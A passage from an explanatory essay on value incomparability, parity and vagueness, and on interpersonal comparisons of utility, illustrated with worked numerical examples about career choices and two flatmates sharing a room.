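*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) defends completeness but begins with examples from philosophers who doubt it. Derek Parfit denied that there are precise truths about which of two ordeals is worse when they differ greatly in both length and intensity. Hans Kamp imagined that Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems, and noted that we have no rule for deciding which is cleverer. John Maynard Keynes compared three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. The first set was the largest, the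 second varied the irrelevant conditions most carefully, and the third supported the generalisation with the widest scope. He thought there was no answer to which generalisation was most probable. If Keynes was right, comparisons of evidence have gaps too, so a gap alone is no reason to call comparisons of value a matter of taste.

### No common unit, and no ranking

Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures the value of both. They are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Writers use these words differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, for example, uses "incommensurable" for the lack of a ranking and reserves "incomparable" for things that stand in no positive relation of value.

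Two things can be ranked even without a common unit. The Pythagoreans found that no length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a regular pentagon, yet the diagonal is plainly longer. Similarly, suppose nobody can say how much quiet a beautiful view is worth. If two flats are equally quiet and alike in every other way, but one has a more beautiful view, that flat is still better. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of value*, defend the general principle, which they call Strong Pareto, that one thing is better than another overall if it is better on one dimension and at least as good on the rest. The principle doesn't determine which flat is better when one has the view and the other has the quiet.

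James Griffin also used "incommensurable" for values that trump others, so that any amount of one is worth more than any amount of the other. For example, someone might think that no number of ice creams could make up for the loss of a friend. This view conflicts with the Archimedean axiom, which rules out infinite differences in value, but she can still rank every option, because she always puts the friend first.

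### A raise of ten dollars

The best-known argument for gaps comes from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and philosophers call it the small-improvement argument. A woman could have a successful career as a clarinettist or as a lawyer. In a version by the philosopher Ruth Chang, the small improvement is a raise of ten dollars for the clarinettist. The argument runs as follows:

1. The clarinet career is neither better nor worse than the law career.
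2. The clarinet career with the raise is better than the clarinet career without it.
3. The clarinet career with the raise is not better than the law career.
4. So the original clarinet career and the law career are not equally good.

If the two careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. The clarinet career with the raise is better than the original clarinet career, so it would also have to be better than the law career, which contradicts step 3. Two rods of equal length differ from the careers in this respect, since lengthening one rod even slightly would make it longer than the other. The careers are therefore not equally good, and step 1 has already ruled out "better" and "worse", so none of the three usual relations holds between them.

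The argument is older than Raz's book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a version about preferences that R. Duncan Luce published in 1958 and attributed to Howard Raiffa. Luce later helped invent conjoint measurement.

The reasoning is valid if "better than" behaves as people usually assume, so critics question the premises. If a woman can't say that law is better, it doesn't follow that it isn't. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy due to the vagueness of "better than". Chang accepts that the argument alone does not rule out vagueness, and tries to rule it out by other means.

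### Four explanations

Raz accepted the result and held that the careers are incomparable. He did not think this made the choice irrational, because the woman has good reasons for either career and reason permits her to take whichever she wants. He also thought that some incomparability is part of what makes certain goods possible. A man offered a large sum to leave his wife for a month may be indignant, but Raz denied that companionship is worth more than money, because that would mean anyone who took the money was acting against reason. He thought that a person who sees the two as comparable has chosen a different kind of life, which may be fulfilling but leaves him incapable of that sort of companionship. Chang objected that this makes incomparability depend on the social conventions a person takes part in.

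Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argued instead for a fourth relation beyond "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she called being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they worked in such different fields that calling them exactly equal seems wrong. To show that they are still comparable, she imagined a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang claimed that one small difference of a single kind cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on up to Michelangelo.

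This resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand. Taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argued that Chang's series relies on the same faulty reasoning if "is comparable with" is vague. If the phrase is precise, he argued, her argument is either circular or unpersuasive to anyone who doubts its conclusion.

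John Broome thought that vagueness explained the original cases as well. Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, even after someone has counted their hairs. Similarly, it may be indefinite whether law is better than music for this woman. Broome tried to prove that vagueness rules out incomparability, using what he called the collapsing principle. The principle implies that if law is not better than music, and it is not definitely false that music is better than law, then music is better.

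Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome that vagueness explains the cases, but they reject his principle because of an example in which a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is not yet definite whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By Broome's principle, the statue is heavier, so it must include at least some of the crown. By similar reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue, so the statue cannot include the whole crown. It would have to include only part of the crown, which is absurd. Carlson also found the principle dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). Philosophers can still favour vagueness because it is simpler. Everyone already accepts that some comparative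 words are vague, and if that explains the hard cases, there is no need for a new relation.

Chang replied that hard comparisons don't feel like borderline cases. If two people disagree about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, they can settle the matter arbitrarily and lose nothing. But if the woman arbitrarily decides that law counts as better, she still seems to face a real question about how the careers compare.

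The remaining possibility is that one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and we may be unable to tell which. This is plausible for real careers, since nobody can foresee thirty years of work. It is less plausible if we imagine that the woman knows everything relevant about both. Parfit thought that the imprecision of some comparisons "is part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". Those who share Moore's view that goodness is independent of our attitudes can easily suppose that its exact amount is hidden from us. This is harder for a constructivist such as Street to suppose, because if the woman knows all the facts and her own values still don't rank the careers, there seems to be nothing left for her to learn.

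Which explanation is right affects what it is rational to do. Chang thinks a choice needs some positive relation between the options to justify it, so rational choice would be impossible if the careers were incomparable, while the woman could take either if they were on a par. But suppose she chooses music, later switches to a slightly worse law career, and then switches to a music career slightly worse than her first. Each switch may be permissible, yet she ends up worse off than she began, and she might even pay to get her first career back. Some philosophers answer that a career needs commitment, which counts against constant switching. Broome answers that when she chooses law over music, she also rejects every worse career in music. She may change her mind later, but only if she repudiates her earlier choice.

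### The case for a complete ranking

Dorr and colleagues argue that completeness is part of the logic of words such as "better", "funnier" and "healthier". They exempt things to which a word does not apply, such as the number five and a song in the case of "bluer". Their first argument is that when people learn that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, they conclude that Kyle's is better. This inference could fail if the papers could be incomparable. Nobody makes the parallel inference about parts, because "my carburettor is not part of your computer" doesn't imply that your computer is part of my carburettor.

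Another argument against the small-improvement argument relies on the principle that a good career is better than one that isn't good. Suppose a series of clarinet careers differ only in pay, each paying ten dollars less than the one before, and the first is good but the last isn't. Somewhere in the series, a good career comes just before one that isn't good. If the small-improvement argument works, there should be a law career that is incomparable with both. If that law career is good, it is better than the clarinet career that isn't good. If it isn't good, the good clarinet career is better than it. Either way, the law career is comparable with one of the two.

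Someone who believes some careers are incomparable could say that incomparability happens to disappear at the boundary between good careers and the rest. But the same reasoning applies to the boundaries of "very good" and "extremely good", so she would have to make more and more exceptions. She could instead deny that good careers are always better than careers that aren't good. This sounds odd but is coherent on some accounts of "good". Suppose a "good" career means one that is better than some standard career. Then a career that is incomparable with the standard is not good, but it might also be incomparable with a career that is good. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) defends the possibility of incomparability against this group of arguments.

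The argument from ordinary inferences has weaknesses too. A referee pointed out to Dorr and colleagues that the inference seems less compelling in the longer form "It is not the case that Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better." They reply that valid inferences need not look valid. They also assume that every statement is either true or not true, even when its words are vague, and some philosophers of vagueness reject that assumption.

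Wlodek Rabinowicz offers a different reason to expect gaps. He holds that one thing is better than another when reason requires everyone to prefer it, and that two things are on a par when reason permits a preference either way. If reason permits the woman to prefer either music or law, neither is better. Dorr and colleagues reject this analysis because of a case in which reason permits her only two attitudes, preferring music or being indifferent. Music would then be at least as good as law but not vice versa, yet music would not be better. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept that result.

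Dorr and colleagues also doubt the small-improvement argument itself. People often use "equally good" loosely. If the head of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to object that one of them would have been ahead if she had taught one more class. Talk of a ten-dollar raise makes people apply a finer standard. If so, the woman may accept step 1 by the loose standard and step 2 by the finer one, and no single standard makes all the premises true.

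This is a strong case against treating every hard comparison as a gap. But on their view it may still be indefinite which career is better, so completeness would help the woman decide no more than Raz's view does. They also have to accept that some exact weighting of pay against satisfaction is correct, even though nothing seems to favour it over slightly different ones. They find this no harder to believe than that a single cent can determine whether a career is good.

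### Gaps as facts

None of these explanations makes comparisons of value subjective. If the two careers are incomparable or on a par, that may be true whatever anyone thinks of them, and competent judges might agree about it. A person who insisted that law was better would then be mistaken. If we just don't know how the careers compare, the objective ranking is complete, although judges may never agree on it. If the comparison is vague, it has no definite answer for these two careers but may have one for other pairs, just as some men are definitely bald even though "bald" is vague. Raz's husband is a harder case, because whether money and companionship can be compared seems to depend on what people in his society understand by marriage.

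Someone who believes in objective gaps between values also needs some clear comparisons, because Mackie's error theory implies gaps everywhere. For example, Raz can say that friendship is objectively better than counting grass, and Mackie can't.

### Numbers for careers that have no ranking

A single number for each career cannot represent a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater. If we give equal numbers to careers when neither is better, the law career gets the same number as both the original clarinet career and the clarinet career with the raise. The two clarinet careers then have the same number, although the one with the raise is better. For this reason, according to *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, not even an ordinal scale can represent such cases.

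Rabinowicz notes that vectors (lists of numbers) might still do so. The table gives each career invented scores for satisfaction and pay. The last two columns combine these scores, first with weights of 0.4 on satisfaction and 0.6 on pay, then with the weights reversed.

| Career | Satisfaction | Pay | Total, satisfaction 0.4 | Total, satisfaction 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarinet | 8 | 5 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
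| Clarinet with a raise | 8 | 5.1 | 6.26 | 6.84 |
| Law | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Dull office job | 1 | 6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Strong Pareto needs only the satisfaction and pay columns, and only the order of the numbers in each. It ranks the clarinet career with the raise above the original and, as Raz would want, ranks neither above law. But it also fails to rank the clarinet career above the dull office job, which pays a little more. We can fill that unwanted gap by allowing a range of weights and calling one career better when its total is higher under every weight in the range. With weights on satisfaction from 0.4 to 0.6, the clarinet career beats the office job and still neither beats nor loses to law. However, these totals are meaningful only if satisfaction and pay come in amounts, not just in an order.

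Giving each career an interval of values, such as 6.2 to 6.8 for the clarinet, is simpler, but it can fail to count a raise as an improvement. One career is better than another only when its whole interval lies above the other's, and the clarinet career with the raise runs from 6.26 to 6.84, which overlaps with the original. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang gives a proof that representing value by intervals is incompatible with parity.

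The same set of weights fits several of the explanations, so we can't tell from the weights alone which explanation is right. For Rabinowicz, each weight could stand for a preference that reason permits. For Broome, each could stand for one way of making "better" precise. Someone who thinks the explanation is ignorance could say that one weight is correct but we don't know which.

They can still guide some choices that comparing the careers pair by pair does not settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem that Caspar Hare raised in 2010. Suppose a coin toss will decide the woman's career, and she can choose between two bets. The first gives her the clarinet career with a raise on heads and the law career with a raise on tails. The second gives her the ordinary law career on heads and the ordinary clarinet career on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, she cannot rank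 the careers the two bets would give her. Hare still thinks she should take the first bet, because it guarantees her a raise. If a raise adds 0.1 to the pay score in law as well, the first bet has an average total of 6.56 when satisfaction has a weight of 0.4, and 6.54 when it has a weight of 0.6. The second bet averages 6.5 with either weight, so the first is better in both cases.

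## Comparing one person's gain with another's

Many decisions set one person's gain against another's loss, whereas the career choice set one woman's satisfaction against her own pay. Suppose Ann and Bob share a flat with a spare room. Ann plays the cello and Bob mends bicycles. They can make the room into a practice room (x), make it into a workshop (y) or leave it empty (z). Ann likes x best, but she prefers y to z because a workshop would get the bicycles out of the hall. Bob likes y best, but he prefers x to z because a practice room would muffle the cello. To work out whether x or y is better for the two of them together, they seem to need to know whether Ann would gain more from having x instead of y than Bob would lose.

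Comparing gains and losses in this way differs from comparing levels, as when we say that Ann is better off than Bob. We can know one without the other. If two climbers have each gone up a hundred metres since breakfast, we know that their gains are equal, but we don't know which of them is higher.

### A scale for one person

An interviewer can put numbers on Ann's preferences with the kind of lottery that von Neumann and Morgenstern considered, a procedure known as the standard gamble. Ann chooses between y for certain and a lottery that gives her x with probability p and z otherwise. The interviewer adjusts p until she no longer minds which she gets, which happens at 0.4. If we give x the number 10 and z the number 0, then

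u(y) = 0.4 × u(x) + 0.6 × u(z) = 4.

Bob's best option is y, so the interviewer asks him to choose between x for certain and a lottery between y and z. He is indifferent when the chance of y is 0.375. If we score y as 8 and z as 0, x scores 3.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that this works for anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet certain conditions. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, sets out three. Ann must be able to rank all the lotteries without cycles. If she prefers x to y and y to z, then some lottery between x and z must be better than y and another must be worse. And if she prefers x to y, she must also prefer a 30 per cent chance of x to a 30 per cent chance of y when the other 70 per cent is the same in both lotteries. These conditions resemble the axioms for rods, and the third plays the same role as independence does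 there. Anyone who meets them has a utility function in which the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. These utilities form an interval scale, with only its zero and unit left to choose.

On Ann's scale, the step from y to x (6) is one and a half times the step from z to y (4), but that doesn't mean it would improve her life by one and a half times as much. Another cellist might benefit from each use of the room exactly as Ann would, but hate taking chances. She might want a 70 per cent chance of x before giving up the certainty of y. Her number for y would then be 7 and Ann's 4, although y would do them the same amount of good.

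To read the numbers as amounts of well-being, we have to assume what philosophers call Bernoulli's hypothesis. As Sevilla explains in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (2009), this hypothesis holds that people choose among gambles so as to maximise their expected well-being, and it is not part of expected utility theory. Amartya Sen and John Weymark have disputed it, and John Broome and Hilary Greaves have defended it. One defence is that we have no clearer idea of an amount of good than the one we use when we weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. On that view, the cautious cellist isn't like Ann after all, because anyone who insists on better odds must have more to lose. But people can also compare steps directly. If Ann judged her two steps to be equal while her choices among gambles implied sizes of 4 and 6, we would have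 to decide which result to believe.

### Bob's free unit

Suppose Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, so that Ann's numbers measure her well-being and Bob's measure his. They still have no unit in common.

| | Ann | Bob | Sum | Bob's numbers doubled | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (practice room) | 10 | 3 | 13 | 6 | 16 |
| y (workshop) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| z (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

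With the first set of numbers, x has the larger sum, because Ann gains 6 from having x instead of y and Bob loses 5. When we double Bob's numbers, his loss becomes 10, so y has the larger sum. Yet Bob makes the same choices either way. He is still indifferent between x and a 37.5 per cent chance of y, since 6 is 37.5 per cent of 16. We can't determine from Bob's or Ann's choices which column to use.

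Adding a constant to Bob's numbers would distort the comparison less. If we added 100 to each, Bob would appear far better off than Ann whatever they did with the room, but x's total would still be one point higher than y's. To compare sums for the same people, we therefore need a shared unit but not a shared zero.

The economist William Stanley Jevons described this difficulty in the nineteenth century. He wrote that one person might feel everything a thousand times as strongly as another and nobody would ever discover the difference, because each person weighs a motive only against other motives in the same mind.

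### What Robbins denied

Many economists continued to compare different people's satisfaction anyway. Alfred Marshall thought a pound brought much more satisfaction to an ordinary poor man than to an ordinary rich one, and Arthur Pigou concluded that moving income from the rich to poorer people of similar temperament must increase total satisfaction. Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, notes that progressive taxation relies on the same kind of comparison.

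Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that introspection doesn't let one person measure what goes on in another's mind, and that "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." He and his followers combined two claims that need separate treatment: that nobody can verify a comparison between persons, and that such a comparison is a value judgement.

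The table supports the first claim, at least if choices are the only evidence. But Robbins allowed economists to use introspection as well as observation. According to Drakopoulos, the economist Terence Hutchison saw a contradiction in Robbins accepting introspective comparisons within one mind as a basis for the theory of consumers but rejecting comparisons between minds as a basis for judging welfare. Robbins could have answered that a consumer can at least introspect on both of her own satisfactions, while nobody can introspect on both Ann's and Bob's.

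The second claim doesn't follow from the first. We will never find out whether Julius Caesar had a headache on the morning he crossed the Rubicon, but guessing that he did isn't a value judgement. Yew-Kwang Ng, an economist who has defended comparisons between persons, called them "subjective judgements of fact". Such comparisons also don't settle what anyone ought to do. Bob could agree that Ann would gain more from the room than he would lose, and still think he should have it because he pays more of the rent.

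A value judgement can enter when someone picks the unit. If we double Bob's numbers because that seems fair to him, the new sum depends on our idea of fairness, and Robbins would have been right to want us to admit it. Drakopoulos reports that Robbins would accept comparisons in economic policy as long as people stated openly that they were normative. Roy Harrod had defended the comparisons, but Robbins (1997) described the practical implications of their disagreement as very slender in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment he first published in 1938.

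### Giving everyone the same range

If people's choices don't determine the unit, a rule might set it. The simplest proposal assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best. Ann's numbers become 1 for x, 0.4 for y and 0 for z, and Bob's become 0.375, 1 and 0. Option y then has the highest total, 1.4 against 1.375 for x.

The result depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a fourth option, filling the room with lilies. Ann would like this exactly as much as an empty room, so it is worth 0 to her. Bob has a severe allergy, so it is worth -12 to him on his original scale. His range now runs from -12 to 8, which makes x worth 0.75 to him and y worth 1. Now x wins, by 1.75 to 1.4. Bob loses the workshop because of an option that he and Ann would both reject, and that doesn't change how either of them feels about x or y.

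Another rule gives everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) cites a manuscript by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord on using variance for a related problem, comparing how much is at stake according to different moral theories. For Ann and Bob, we divide each person's numbers by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Variance depends on all the options, including those between best and worst, so a single extreme option needn't set the scale by itself. An extreme option still has a large effect here, as the sums in the table show.

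| Options on the list | Range 0 to 1: x | Range 0 to 1: y | Equal variance: x | Equal variance: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and z | 1.375 | 1.4 | 3.34 | 3.40 |
| x, y, z and the lilies | 1.75 | 1.4 | 2.85 | 2.06 |
| x, y, z and a second workshop plan | 1.375 | 1.4 | 3.68 | 3.46 |

The last row shows a problem that only the variance rule has. The second workshop plan differs from the first only in the colour of the shelves, which neither Ann nor Bob cares about, so both plans are worth 4 to her and 8 to him. Listing the workshop twice makes it lose to the practice room. One could avoid this by treating the two plans as one option, or by giving each half the weight, but then someone has to decide which differences between options matter.

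Both rules could avoid the lilies problem by using everything Ann and Bob could ever face instead of a short list. A deeper objection would remain, because each rule assumes that people have equal capacities, in one case an equal distance between their best and worst and in the other an equal spread. Sen wanted to allow for people with a lower capacity for satisfaction. If Bob has a depression that dulls even his best days, setting his best equal to Ann's assumes the comparison that the rule was meant to establish.

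### Counting noticeable steps

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as a unit, equal for all pleasures and all people. If Ann could notice nine steps of improvement from y to x, and Bob could notice twenty from x to y, then in a move from y to x, Bob's loss would count for more than twice Ann's gain. This method doesn't assume that everyone has the same range, and adding the lilies to the list wouldn't change the count. Edgeworth thought that some people had a greater capacity for happiness than others, and Drakopoulos gives this as the main reason Edgeworth rejected progressive taxation at the time.

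Ng revived and defended the idea in *Bentham or Bergson?* (1975). Ng thought that a society must be better off if a change gives half its people a just noticeable gain and the other half a loss too small for them to notice. That loss could be almost as large as a noticeable one, so a just noticeable gain to one person must outweigh any unnoticeable loss to another. If this holds whoever gains and whoever loses, everyone's smallest noticeable step should have the same weight.

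Someone who doubts that the steps are equal has little reason to accept Ng's premise about groups. A trained wine taster may be able to tell apart ten grades of claret and her husband only three, yet he may gain as much enjoyment as she does from moving from the worst to the best. Stevens's work on loudness raises a similar doubt about steps within a single person, because his listeners did not judge tones separated by equal numbers of noticeable steps to be equally far apart in loudness.

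Detection thresholds are also harder to measure for wellbeing than for sound. An experimenter can repeatedly play two tones, ask which is louder, and define the threshold as the difference that the listener detects in, say, 75 per cent of trials. But nobody can, hundreds of times, have Ann live with a practice room and then with a very slightly better one, and ask her which life was going better. Ng (1997) nevertheless argues that economists should not avoid using subjective concepts, or comparing them between people, when choices provide too little information.

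### Preferring to be Ann

Harsanyi, who also proved a theorem about adding utilities, tried to derive the common unit from preferences. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances (Gandjour, *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, 2024). The observer might prefer being Ann with a practice room to being Bob with a workshop. Philosophers call this an extended preference.

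Extended preferences would provide the comparison between Ann's units and Bob's that their own choices don't. Suppose the observer has an even chance of being Ann or Bob and doesn't mind whether the flat gets a practice room or a workshop. For the observer, gaining 6 units as Ann then exactly balances losing 5 units as Bob, so one of Bob's units is worth 1.2 of Ann's. Harsanyi called such a figure a conversion ratio.

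Some philosophers doubt that these preferences make sense, because Ann can't be Bob. Matthew Adler gives the example of an observer born in 1980 who has to compare a life in the first century BC with one in the sixteenth century AD. Greaves and Lederman think the doubt is misplaced. People often prefer things they know they can't have, as when a sick woman wishes she were well though there is no cure. We can also think about who we are without thinking about a named person. The philosopher John Perry noticed that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar, but straightened the sack in his own trolley only when he realised that he was the one spilling it. He may have believed all along that whoever was spilling it ought to stop. Greaves and Lederman argue that if beliefs can be self-locating in this way, preferences can be too.

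A more serious worry is that different observers may have different extended preferences, and so different conversion ratios. Harsanyi thought that all observers would eventually agree. He argued that tastes have causes, and that if we include the causes of Ann's and Bob's tastes in the description of their lives, two informed observers will have nothing left to disagree about. Broome replied with an example that Greaves and Lederman take up. Olga wants to be an academic, and Neil wants to be a banker because he values high earnings. Olga would also rather have an academic's life, with an academic's tastes and upbringing, than a banker's life with a banker's tastes and upbringing. Neil has the reverse preference. Upbringing explains their preferences, but describing it to them doesn't change what they prefer.

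Greaves and Lederman show that this kind of disagreement can produce a contradiction. To fill in their example, suppose Neil has more talent for academic work and Olga has more talent for banking. Their rankings, from best to worst, might be as follows.

| Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|
| Being Neil as an academic | Being Olga as a banker |
| Being Olga as an academic | Being Neil as a banker |
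| Being Olga as a banker | Being Neil as an academic |
| Being Neil as a banker | Being Olga as an academic |

Olga prefers being an academic to being a banker, and Neil prefers the reverse. If each person's well-being depends on their own preferences, Olga is better off as an academic and Neil is better off as a banker. Suppose also that when everyone prefers one life to another, that life is better. Olga and Neil both rank Neil as an academic above Olga as an academic, and Olga as a banker above Neil as a banker. Together, these claims imply that Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, who is better off than Olga as a banker, who is better off than Neil as a banker, who is better off than Neil as an academic. This is impossible, because "better off than" can't go in a circle.

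Harsanyi avoids it by requiring every observer to accept each person's own ranking of that person's possible lives. Olga must then agree that being Neil is better if he is a banker. Harsanyi called this requirement the principle of acceptance and presented it as a matter of respecting other people's tastes. But Olga can respect Neil's right to choose banking and still prefer that, if she were Neil and had all his tastes, those tastes went unfulfilled.

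Greaves and Lederman argue that a defender of extended preferences has three options, all of them bad. The first is to let Olga disagree with Neil about Neil's life and give up the view that his well-being depends on his own preferences. The second is to hold that informed and rational observers never rank a worse life above a better one, but may differ where neither life is better. A single informed person who regards education as a curse is then enough to make lives with more and less schooling incomparable, and a country of millions will contain someone like that for almost any comparison. The third is to require rational preferences to match the facts about well-being exactly. Observers will then agree, but the account is circular, because it defines rational preferences by the facts about well-being, and those facts are supposed to depend on rational preferences. Greaves and Lederman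 compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those who believe the truths of mathematics.

In Adler's own proposal, the observer judges Ann's and Bob's outcomes out of sympathy for each of them, instead of imagining being them. Greaves and Lederman reply that when a sympathetic observer ranks Ann above Bob, the ranking is a belief about who is better off. Such a belief may be correct, but it can't be what makes Ann better off.

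### Hausman's argument from failure

Daniel Hausman drew a more radical conclusion in *Mind* in 1995. He argued that if well-being were the satisfaction of preferences, we could not compare one person's well-being with another's in a morally acceptable way. Utilitarianism and almost every other moral view require such comparisons, since both benevolence and justice involve weighing one person's good against another's. Hausman thinks well-being must therefore be something other than preference satisfaction, since otherwise nearly all of morality would be untenable. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Grilo 2026) contains a detailed AI-written summary of the article that Hausman called accurate.

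Most of the argument is about what it could mean for Ann's preferences to be better satisfied than Bob's. Hausman takes "utility" to mean only how high something comes in a person's ranking. If the ranking gives only an order, not amounts, we can say that Ann has reached the top or bottom of hers, but we can't compare a position in the middle of her ranking with one in the middle of Bob's. Counting the options below each position doesn't help, because there is no single right way to divide the world into options. If gambles between options also count, there are infinitely many options below any middle position.

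If the ranking does have amounts, and also a top and a bottom, Hausman holds that the only correct way to compare people is to set everyone's bottom at 0 and everyone's top at 1. He derives this zero-one rule from the theory he is attacking, which equates well-being with preference satisfaction, and doesn't defend it as fair. If Ann and Bob each have everything they want, neither has any unsatisfied preference, so on that theory they are equally well off. Saying that Ann's top is higher than Bob's brings in some other idea of how well a life can go.

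The scale covers everything a person has conceived of, so the lilies don't change Bob's scale if he has already thought of them. But suppose Bob reads a horror novel and learns of a torture he had never imagined. The bottom of his scale is now lower, so everything else he might get lies higher up. According to the rule, he is better off for having read about the torture. The difference between x and y is also a smaller part of his range, which strengthens Ann's claim to the room. Peter Hammond pointed out that if a society promised everyone 90 per cent of their maximum, greedy people would receive far more than people who are easy to please. Hausman agrees that such results are unacceptable, but he blames the theory that well-being is preference satisfaction. He thinks the zero-one rule only shows what that theory implies.

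The philosopher Julius Sensat offered an analogy with temperature. Suppose chemists who have no common temperature scale mark each liquid's freezing point as 0 and its boiling point as 1. Ethanol freezes at about -114 degrees Celsius and boils at about 78, so in a room at 20 degrees it is about 70 per cent of the way up its range. Water is 20 per cent of the way up. The chemists would call the ethanol hotter, although both liquids are at the same temperature. Hausman replies that if "hot" meant how far a liquid is between its freezing and boiling points, the ethanol would be hotter, and that the chemists need a better concept. He thinks people who identify well-being with preference satisfaction need a better concept too.

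Sevilla gives a case that supports Hausman's conclusion. Two men each have the option they would choose over every other, but one is deeply depressed and the other is happy. Under the zero-one rule, they count as equally well off. Someone who objects that a man can't be depressed when he has his first choice is relying on a fact about feelings, and the theory was supposed to work without such facts.

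Critics have attacked Hausman's step from preference satisfaction to the zero-one rule. In her 1996 reply, which reuses his title, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub argues that his arguments for the rule fail. She adds that if a theory of well-being must permit acceptable comparisons to be tenable, other plausible theories may be untenable too. A hedonist, for instance, has to compare Ann's pleasure with Bob's, the problem Jevons thought insoluble.

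Greaves and Lederman suggest a way to resist the rule. We commonly say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another child does. If the strengths of desires really are comparable between people, then Ann can want her first choice more than Bob wants his, and there is no reason to give both the number 1. Hausman would say that this appeals to something other than a place in a ranking. He would be right, but a defender of the preference theory may never have thought that a preference was only a place in a ranking. She still has to explain how anyone could find out which child wants the ice cream more.

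### What would settle a comparison

List distinguishes whether the evidence settles a comparison between persons from whether such comparisons are possible at all, two questions that Robbins's followers tended to confuse. Evidence determines a comparison if it implies it. A comparison is underdetermined if the evidence is consistent with both it and a rival. It is indeterminate if there is also no fact about which is correct. Suppose two people hide the same number of coins in two boxes and nobody looks inside. The evidence may leave open which box is heavier, but there is still a fact about it.

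He borrows the distinction from W. V. Quine's work on translation. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine held that no observation of what people say could decide between them. Linguists still translate, by choosing the simpler scheme and keeping to it.

As the example of Ann and Bob shows, people's choices among options and lotteries are never enough to compare their utilities. List therefore asks what would follow if we also had some outward sign of utility, such as a facial expression, a change in heartbeat or a pattern of brain activity. We would still have to assume that the same sign goes with the same utility in everyone, because Bob might feel twice what Ann feels when they smile the same way. Which comparisons we can then make depends on the kind of sign. A sign of how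 good an option is for someone shows who is better off. A sign of how much a switch between options matters to someone, such as how quickly she chooses when forced to, can show who gains more if we also know each person's preferences among lotteries. A sign that shows only whether someone is above or below a neutral point, such as the line between pleasure and pain, lets us sort people only into those groups.

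List describes three attitudes to the assumption. A realist thinks it is true, perhaps because feelings of a given strength just are brain states of a given kind. Sevilla holds a similar view and hopes that brain science will eventually let us compare people's evaluations of their own lives. A pragmatist such as Harsanyi accepts the assumption as good scientific method. He argued that if two people have similar preferences and react in the same way, it is unjustified to suppose a hidden difference between them. A sceptic sees no scientific reason to suppose either a difference or a similarity. The pragmatist's rule seems reasonable when Ann and Bob react alike, but it gives less guidance when they don't. If Bob grew up in a family where nobody showed emotion, he may feel as much pleasure when he smiles faintly as Ann does when she laughs.

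We can also break the tie without any outward signs by stipulating that certain changes count as equal gains for everyone. Suppose that moving from hunger to regular meals is worth 12 to Ann and 6 to Bob on their original scales. If we count this change as the same gain for both, we have to double Bob's numbers, and y wins by 20 to 16. Formally, this is the zero-one rule with hunger and regular meals in place of worst and best. But the reference points now depend on a judgement about what matters, which List calls normative, rather than on what people happen to imagine. Someone who chose different reference points might favour x.

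List and Hausman disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by utility. List restricts his argument to utility as a mental state, something a person can experience. Hausman attacks the view that a person's well-being consists in the world being as she prefers, whether or not she feels anything. Bob may want a friend living abroad to recover from an illness. If the friend recovers and Bob never hears of it, Bob's preference is satisfied, but no smile or brain scan will show it. Outward signs may therefore help a hedonist compare people's well-being, but not someone who holds the theory Hausman rejects. List's stipulated gains could be applied to that theory too, but Hausman would object that they rely on a standard of well-being that doesn't come from people's preferences.

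The sums for the flat are not objective in the sense of being independent of scale, because doubling Bob's numbers reverses the result. It may still be true, whatever anyone thinks, that Ann would gain more than Bob would lose. If feelings have strengths, there is a fact about how her gain and his loss compare, even though nobody can test Ann's pleasure directly against Bob's as Mohs tested one stone against another.

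## How far people agree when they judge and report value

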